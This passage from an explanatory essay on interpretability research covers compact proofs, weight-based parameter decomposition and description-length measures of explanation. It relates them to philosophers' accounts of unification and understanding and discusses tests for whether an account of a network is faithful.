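Unexplained dimensionality is the number of values someone would still have to measure to determine the model's behavior, given the structure the proof assumes. Brute force assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or 2³⁰ values. Across the 102 strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer unexplained dimensions, which Gross and colleagues take as suggestive evidence that understanding makes proofs shorter.

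Most of the improvement comes from moving from brute force to the cubic proof, a step that depends mainly on the architecture. The cubic proof's 2¹⁴ unexplained dimensions are still more than the model's roughly 8,300 parameters, because the proof treats large products of small matrices as if their entries could take any value. Using knowledge of the learned mechanism reduces the number of operations by another factor of about 16 but lowers the guarantee by 25 percentage points.

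Comparing models under the same proof gives better evidence. Some sub-cubic proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to, which is closer to the truth in some of the 151 models than in others. The bound tended to be higher where the assumption fit better, even though the proof wasn't longer, so the bound measures faithfulness as well as length.

### Why small errors weaken the bound

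A proof has to allow for the worst combination of whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose the right answer leads by 5, and 100 unexplained contributions can each change that lead by up to 0.1. If the contributions are independent, with random signs, they typically add up to about 1, and the model is almost always right. But in the worst case they all reduce the lead, by 10 in total, so the proof can't guarantee the answer.

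Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified the embedding, query and key matrices separately. Each simplification was accurate, but the worst-case error of their product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee trivial. They could avoid this by multiplying out the full matrices, but that takes more operations and makes the proof longer. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up across layers. If so, the problem would be worse in networks deeper than their single-layer models.

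One possible remedy is to estimate typical errors instead of worst-case ones. In 2022, Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed methods of this kind that treat quantities as independent unless there is a reason not to. In the example with 100 contributions, this would give the realistic figure of about 1, but as an estimate rather than a proof.

An estimate based on the weights would then have to be judged against testing the model on random inputs. If a Max-of-4 model is 99.92% accurate, a sample of 10,000 inputs will contain about eight errors. From eight errors, we could infer with 95% confidence that its accuracy is between about 99.84% and 99.97%. This is far more informative than a guarantee of 70% accuracy, and it requires no understanding of the model. Random testing is much worse at finding rare failures, since a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs will almost certainly not appear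 in a sample of 10,000. An estimate from the weights could in principle detect such a failure without an example of it, but the proofs for Max-of-4 are too loose to do so.

Both approaches depend on the distribution of inputs. Gross and colleagues assumed that all sequences were equally likely. The head's copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but this barely matters under that assumption because only about one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers. The same bound would be misleading for someone who planned to use the model on small numbers.

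Gross and colleagues also tested the approach on 604 models trained on sequences of other lengths. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared compact proofs with clustering, SAEs and circuit analysis. They considered compact proofs promising because the method takes into account many of the qualities philosophers of science look for in an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that Chughtai and colleagues' account of how networks combine group elements conflicts with Stander and colleagues' 2024 account. One way to choose between the two accounts would be to turn both into proofs of about the same length and compare the guarantees.

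### Dividing up the weights

SAEs describe a network's activity, but the computation depends on the network's weights. The goal of parameter decomposition is to split the weights into simple pieces, only a few of which are used on any input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an attribution-based version designed to minimize the description length of the mechanisms the network uses on each input. The method estimated each piece's importance from gradients, kept the k most important and trained them to reproduce the network's output. It also penalized pieces that involved more layers or more complicated matrices than necessary.

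Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, point out several problems with that method. Each piece took as much memory as the whole network, researchers had to choose k in advance, and gradients can be a poor guide to importance. Their own method splits each weight matrix W into subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent measures how far the incoming activity extends along one direction, v, and outputs a proportional amount along another, u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition.

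A small network learns to predict the importance g of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always runs at full strength, while one with g = 0 can run at any strength from zero to full. Training minimizes the sum of three quantities, each with its own weight:

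- the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents
- the difference between the original output and the output with random strengths
- the total importance of the subcomponents

The random strengths are meant to prevent lookup tables. If a layer doubles a signal, a misleading decomposition could have one subcomponent that doubles it in news, another that doubles it in fiction and a third that doubles it in computer code. A fourth would multiply the signal by −4, so that the sum is still 2. With only the news subcomponent running, the output on news is correct. But if the fiction subcomponent also runs at full strength, the signal quadruples. Running the other subcomponents at random strengths exposes this error, so training can't treat them as unimportant.

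The method recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models that Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tried, including Elhage and colleagues' model of superposition and two harder models that the attribution-based method could barely handle.

### Decomposing a small language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They trained with both random strengths and an adversary that searches for the strengths that damage the output most. They divided the model's 24 weight matrices, not counting the embeddings, into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were ever used, with an average of 205 in use at each token.

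They tested the result by running the subcomponents in place of the original weights, and compared the loss with that of earlier checkpoints of the same model:

| What runs | Loss | Equivalent share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

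The last row is the fairest test of the short description because it uses only the roughly 205 subcomponents that the method selects for each token. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their results favorably with Gao and colleagues' figure of 10% for GPT-4, because Bushnaq and colleagues replaced a whole model rather than one layer. But the models differ greatly in size, and the measure depends on how efficiently each was trained.

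The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count, as the researchers increased the number available from half the original number to four times the original. Transcoders, in contrast, used nearly all their latents. This suggests that the method largely avoids feature splitting, at least in this model.

The decomposition failed a stricter test, in which the adversary could adjust only the less important subcomponents. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore change the output completely. This matters because researchers want to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model, which works only if the subcomponents for one input don't disturb the others. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that demanding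 complete robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can exploit random interference that hardly ever matters, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

The researchers also manually edited one subcomponent that helps complete emoticons, so that the model would write the letter "o" after the first character. They chose this behavior because only a few subcomponents seemed to be involved. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning caused more side effects than the manual edit on text in general, but fewer on the surrounding text.

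### A penalty that stands in for length

The method doesn't count bits directly. Apart from limiting each subcomponent to one input and one output direction, it encourages simplicity with a penalty on how often each is in use. A subcomponent that is fully important at n positions adds roughly

n × log₂(1 + n)

to the penalty. If one subcomponent does two unrelated jobs at 500 positions each, it adds about 9,970. Two separate subcomponents would add about 8,970 in total, so training favors splitting them.

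Bushnaq and colleagues call their penalty a proxy. They want a short description of the computation, including how subcomponents interact at a nonlinear function, but the penalty applies only to the weights, so a few simple subcomponents could still interact in a complicated way. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no reason to think their penalty is the best one, and that nobody has a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

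### Larger models

In a linkpost for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". A later comparison raises doubts about this version of it. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied the method to one weight matrix in each of three larger models. A language model saw five pieces of text, four of which activated a given subcomponent, and had to pick out the fifth. Guessing would be right 20% of the time:

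| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial decomposition | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Transcoder treated as a decomposition | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Cao and colleagues tie each subcomponent to a feature in the model's activity. They also train the subcomponents to reproduce the output of their own matrix instead of the output of the whole model, which may be many layers away. In Qwen-3-8B, removing subcomponents chosen to affect a particular SAE latent was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones. With the adversarial method, removing the chosen subcomponents was no more selective than removing random ones.

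The comparison isn't entirely fair to the adversarial method, which Bushnaq and colleagues had used to decompose all of a model's matrices together. Cao and colleagues also left out two requirements, which they had found gave mixed or worse results: that the subcomponents add up to the original weights, and that they still work when others run at random strengths. But these requirements rule out lookup tables, so the more interpretable subcomponents may be harder to combine into an account of the whole model.

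### Counting the connections

Dividing a network into simpler parts also creates connections between them, which an explanation has to describe. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, include this cost in what they call compositional description length:

total = bits for the wiring + bits for the parts + bits for interpreting the parts

Under this approach, the description of each part must be accurate enough to reconstruct what that part does, within a chosen tolerance. The best explanation is the shortest one that meets this requirement.

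Their worked example is a small linear classifier that identifies an animal and its color from 64 inputs. They assign 8 bits to each parameter and 16 bits to each part or wire:

| Description | Parts and wires | Parameters | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large matrix | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Three matrices, with a shared path to animal and color | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Three matrices, with separate paths | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

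Separating the two paths gives the shortest description, which matches the intuition that animal and color are different questions. Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact constants matter less than the order of the results, but the constants can change the order too. The separate paths need 448 fewer bits for parameters than the single matrix but add six parts and wires, so the single matrix would be the shortest description if each part or wire took more than about 75 bits to describe.

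The example leaves out the effort of interpreting the parts, which depends on the reader. The researchers prove that a shorter representation always gives a shorter total if the code assigns fewer bits to representations that are easier to interpret. But designing such a code requires knowing in advance what people find easy to interpret.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three common measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of things it refers to, the number of bits in its description, and its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that can generate it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. The last two can differ greatly even for a Max-of-4 model. Its parameters take about 33 kilobytes at 32 bits each. The training program and its random seed could take only a few kilobytes and would reproduce every parameter, but they would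 not explain how the model finds the largest number.

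## Whether compression or reuse amounts to understanding

Measures based on length or shared parts rest on the old idea from the philosophy of science that people understand the world better when they can derive more of it from less. Philosophers have found cases where this idea fails, and several have close counterparts in interpretability research.

### Fewer facts to take for granted

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, asked why the kinetic theory of gases is a good explanation. Physicists can derive the Boyle-Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, by assuming that a gas consists of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. Friedman argued that if the theory did nothing else, it would replace one unexplained fact with another. But the laws of mechanics also account for how gases diffuse, how planets orbit and how bodies fall,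 so several independent facts reduce to one. In his view, we understand more when fewer facts remain unexplained overall, even if those facts are as strange as the ones in quantum mechanics.

By this standard, tracing one circuit in a language model achieves little by itself, because the roles of its attention heads become new unexplained facts. It achieves more when the same heads, in the same roles, also account for other behaviors, which researchers try to show with experiments on reuse across tasks.

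Facts are hard to count because joining four laws with "and" produces a single sentence that implies all four without explaining any of them. Friedman therefore counts statements as separate if people could have sufficient grounds for accepting one without having sufficient grounds for the others. Each of the four laws has its own evidence, so the combined sentence still counts as four. Friedman admits that he has nothing "very illuminating" to add about when grounds are separate.

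Rai and colleagues' mixed circuit for addition problems and questions about boxes has the same flaw as the long sentence. Researchers could have found and tested the mechanism for either task without studying the other task, so by Friedman's count the circuit contains two mechanisms.

### Fewer patterns of argument

In *Explanatory Unification* (1981) and *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure* (1989), Kitcher proposed counting patterns of argument instead of facts. A pattern is a template with blanks, and rules specifying how to fill the blanks and which lines follow from which. One of his examples is "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", where A is a gene variant and P is a trait. A set of patterns unifies more if it yields more conclusions from fewer, more stringent patterns. A more stringent pattern puts tighter limits on what counts as an instance.

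The standard account of induction heads is both general and precise. If B followed A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, an induction head raises the probability of B. This template covers every pair of tokens and specifies which token the head should favor. A template such as "some heads attend to whatever matters in the prompt" covers more tasks but rules out very little. Overlap scores can't distinguish these cases because they count shared heads and don't measure how precisely anyone can describe what the heads do.

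Kitcher also rules out using a pattern selectively. Someone who uses a pattern to explain the path of Mars must accept what the same pattern implies for Venus. Similarly, anyone who claims that GPT-2 small finds the indirect object by suppressing the repeated name must expect it to make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this, and the model did make more mistakes.

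### Unification that explains nothing

A single argument pattern, "A, therefore A", can derive every accepted statement. The counterpart for a neural network is the claim that the model outputs whatever its weights compute. Kitcher requires patterns to be stringent in order to exclude ones like these, but he gives no general way to measure stringency or to weigh it against the number of conclusions a pattern yields.

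Description length handles this case better because it includes the bits needed to fill in a pattern's blanks. Suppose there are 1,000 facts that each take 20 bits to state. The pattern "A, therefore A" is very short, but someone using it must still state every fact in full, so the total is slightly more than 20,000 bits. A pattern that takes 500 bits to state and 5 bits to fill in for each fact would bring the total to 5,500 bits.

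Neither approach easily accounts for the direction of explanation. If we know the angle of the sun, we can calculate the length of a tower's shadow from the tower's height, or the height from the shadow. Only the first calculation explains its result. But if H(X) is the average number of bits needed to state X, and H(Y | X) is the number needed to state Y for someone who already knows X, then

H(height) + H(shadow | height) = H(shadow) + H(height | shadow)

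If the tower has eight equally likely heights and each casts a different shadow, both sides equal 3 bits.

Kitcher replies that our beliefs about causes come from the patterns of argument that best unify science, and that those patterns derive a shadow's length from a tower's height. Critics object that unifying power can't determine the direction of explanation, since a pattern that runs from effects to causes might cover just as much.

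Interpretability researchers have an advantage here because they know the order in which a network's layers run, but order alone doesn't establish causation. Friedman mentions that a barometer can predict a storm without explaining it. Likewise, a latent in an early layer can predict a model's answer because both depend on the same words in the prompt. To find out whether the answer depends on the latent, researchers have to change the latent and see whether the answer changes, because they can't learn this from compression alone.

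### The zip file and the stenographer

Wilkenfeld (2019) argues in *Understanding as Compression* that one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate representation. He recalls a fellow student who memorized an entire proof about a system of logic. The student would have been lost after forgetting one step, whereas an experienced logician could rebuild the proof from its main ideas and some general methods.

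The standard objection to equating compression with understanding is that zipping a file also compresses it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, doubt that this generally helps anyone understand the file's contents. Wilkenfeld answers that compression counts as understanding only if people can use it in their own thinking.

In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that compression always exploits some structure, and they ask what that structure belongs to. Johannes Kepler reduced Tycho Brahe's records of the planets to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by abbreviating recurring terms. The shorthand might work on other documents with the same notation, but nobody could use it to predict where Venus will be next month, because it exploits structure in the records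 rather than in the planets' motion.

The same question applies to explanations of neural networks. The SAE latents that Heap and colleagues found in randomly initialized transformers seem to have captured structure in the text rather than anything the network had learned. A short explanation can also capture the structure of the task without showing how the network performs it. For example, "this network adds numbers" summarizes thousands of correct answers, but the same description fits a pocket calculator.

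*New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) describes how philosophers who favor mechanistic explanation reject models that only map inputs to outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a similar line between behavioral faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness, where it also matches the network's activity at each layer. Explanatory faithfulness would distinguish an OR gate with two active inputs from one where the second input is only a backup. But as with explained variance, an explanation's score can rise or fall with how well it matches activity that has no effect on the output.

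There may also be no short account to find. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that networks often capture real regularities in their subject, but through many fragments that each work in a limited area rather than through a few general principles. A simple rule could fit the answers of a network like this and still misdescribe how it produces them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that mechanistic interpretability depends on short accounts existing often enough. They conjecture that people can understand the algorithms in networks that generalize, and argue that the field's project is intractable if the conjecture is false.

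### Why people prefer short explanations

Whether an explanation is short depends partly on the language. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and the other usual connectives with a single symbol, the Sheffer stroke, where A ↑ B means "not both A and B". This makes the vocabulary as small as possible, but "A or B" becomes

(A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)

and "A if and only if B" takes six letters and five strokes. Queloz and Beckmann call this a false economy for everyday reasoning, because the small vocabulary makes ordinary statements longer. They add that the reduction is a real discovery for someone studying logic itself. The same compression can therefore be useful for one purpose and useless for another.

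Wilkenfeld thinks the choice of language matters little if the language is expressive enough and there is enough data. This is true of long descriptions, because a sender can include instructions for translating between languages. Suppose the instructions take 500 bits in either direction. The shortest descriptions in the two languages can then differ by at most 500 bits, which is negligible if they take a million bits. But changing the language could reverse the order of two accounts that take 700 and 900 bits, and explanations of small circuits may well be that short.

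People also have reasons unrelated to truth for preferring short explanations. Queloz and Beckmann argue that experts need to demonstrate their competence quickly and pass it on to students, and that both needs favor a few clear principles. A network trained only to predict accurately doesn't have to do either, so Queloz and Beckmann expect its internal model to be complicated. If they are right, a preference for short accounts of networks partly reflects readers' needs.

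A better reason to value simplicity is that it guards against overfitting, where an account matches accidental details of the data. Wilkenfeld compares two curves for the same 22 data points, a quadratic that captures the general shape with some error and a degree-ten polynomial that follows the points much more closely. He accepts that the more complicated curve gives more understanding of those 22 points alone, but the quadratic is better for predicting others. The shortest explanation of a model's behavior on a set of test prompts may also be a poor guide to what the model does on other prompts.

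Description length also doesn't reflect how much an exception matters. Identifying one exception among 10,000 prompts takes about 13 bits, whether the model misspelled a greeting or disclosed a password. Wilkenfeld partly avoids this problem by counting only the kind of information that is useful in context. A researcher could similarly give more weight to prompts that involve passwords, but then the researcher's purpose, not compression, determines what the explanation has to include.

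### Simplicity as one virtue among several

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use simplicity to choose between valid explanations. A valid explanation must describe a chain of causes step by step and make predictions that could turn out false. In choosing between them, they give the most weight to simplicity and two other virtues, one of which is fruitfulness, the probability that an explanation assigns to data nobody had when the explanation was devised.

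The other is being hard to vary. An explanation E has this virtue if no small edit would increase

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) is its complexity. If k is the length in bits and the logarithm is to base 2, this is just the total description length with the sign reversed. The test compares an explanation only with its close neighbors, so two very different accounts of the same circuit can both pass.

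Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define a quantity that resembles reuse, which they call co-explanation:

log P(all the data | E) − Σ log P(each observation | E)

Suppose a model answers each of two prompts in French or English with equal probability, and both answers are in French. If one mechanism sets the language for both prompts, the probability of this result is 1/2. If two unrelated mechanisms set it, the probability is 1/4. Each answer alone has a probability of 1/2 in both cases, so co-explanation is 1 bit for the single mechanism and 0 bits for the separate ones.

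One matching pair of answers is weak evidence, since two unrelated mechanisms would choose the same language half the time. But they would agree on ten pairs in a row only about once in 1,000 trials, and a single disagreement would refute the simpler account. The claim that two behaviors share a mechanism is therefore easy to test if it predicts how they vary together, which a list of shared components does not.

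### What an explanation may leave out

Every short explanation leaves something out, and this isn't always a fault. Kitcher gives the example of a city where, over a century, about 104 boys are born for every 100 girls. A complete causal history would cover every conception and pregnancy, but he prefers an explanation that skips these details. Natural selection favors roughly equal numbers of men and women at reproductive age, and more boys than girls die before then, so slightly more boys have to be born.

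Philosophers of mechanism broadly agree that more detail isn't always better. Kohar's slides, *mechanistic explanatory texts*, quote Craver and Kaplan's standard that a complete mechanism for P rather than P′ contains all and only the factors relevant to that contrast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports that Craver also accepts that scientists have legitimate practical reasons for omitting details.

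This standard closely matches the tests for circuits. "All" corresponds to completeness, "only" corresponds to minimality, and the contrast depends on the ablation. With mean ablation, the question is why GPT-2 small answers "Mary" rather than another name, while with zero ablation it is closer to why "Mary" rather than any other word.

Idealizations include assumptions that people know to be false. The ideal gas law ignores the attraction between molecules, and Wilkenfeld cites it as a simplification that helps people understand gases. Physicists can use it safely because they know what it ignores and when this starts to matter, such as at high pressure. When an explanation omits something nobody has found, people can't tell when the omission will matter.

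Suppose a network adds two numbers from 0 to 99 and gets 9,900 of the 10,000 possible sums right. Researchers conclude that it adds the units digits, carries a one if necessary, and then adds the tens digits. Their account leaves out two facts:

- Two attention heads can each deliver the carried one, and the account doesn't say which does so on a given sum. The researchers wanted to know why 35 + 37 gives 72 rather than 62. They silenced each head in turn and the answers stayed the same, so they left this detail out on purpose. It would matter to someone asking how the network copes with damage.
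- All 100 errors occur when the first number is 99. The researchers never looked at the errors, so they don't know this. Their account predicts the right answer to 99 + 5, and the network gives a wrong one.

The published account matches 99% of the network's answers but omits both facts. Readers can't tell from the score that one omission is harmless and the other is a gap. The researchers could help by reporting what they deliberately ignored, how they tested it, and which inputs the account doesn't explain.

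### Telling a compact account from a neat story

Queloz and Beckmann list signs that a person understands a subject, including predicting new cases, answering questions about hypothetical changes, and making errors that follow from the limits of the person's assumptions. Similar tests can show whether an account of a network describes how the network works.

The easiest test for the network that adds is to give it sums that were not in its training data. Correct answers would rule out memorization alone, but they would not show that the network carries digits, because every correct method of addition gives the same answers.

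Interventions can distinguish these methods. If the network adds by carrying, copying the carry signal from 35 + 37 into 31 + 42 should change the answer from 73 to 83. But a supposed carry variable can pass a test like this even if the model doesn't rely on it, as Sutter and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B.

Another test is to remove the variable. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 45 add up to ten or more. If all pairs are equally common, a model that could no longer carry would get about 45% of its sums wrong. Llama's accuracy barely fell when Sutter and colleagues removed the supposed variable, so either the model didn't depend on it or other parts of the model took over its role.

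Hu and colleagues describe a mouse experiment that distinguished between possibilities like these. When researchers briefly silenced a motor planning area on one side of the brain, its activity quickly returned to its earlier pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement. This showed that each side could maintain the plan and help restore the other. In Llama, researchers could look for other parts that carry the same information and remove them together with the supposed variable.

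Hu and colleagues also recommend stating what operation a part performs, then predicting which later quantities should change and which should not. For example, if a part carries a digit in addition, changing the carry signal should alter the tens digit and leave the units digit alone. If we say only that a head "helps with addition", we can predict only that something will get worse.

Predicting the network's mistakes is another test of an explanation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues used their circuit for closing brackets to predict that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. A description of the task alone wouldn't be enough to predict such failures. Anyone who knows arithmetic could predict the adding network's 9,900 correct answers, but predicting the 100 wrong ones requires knowing something about the network.
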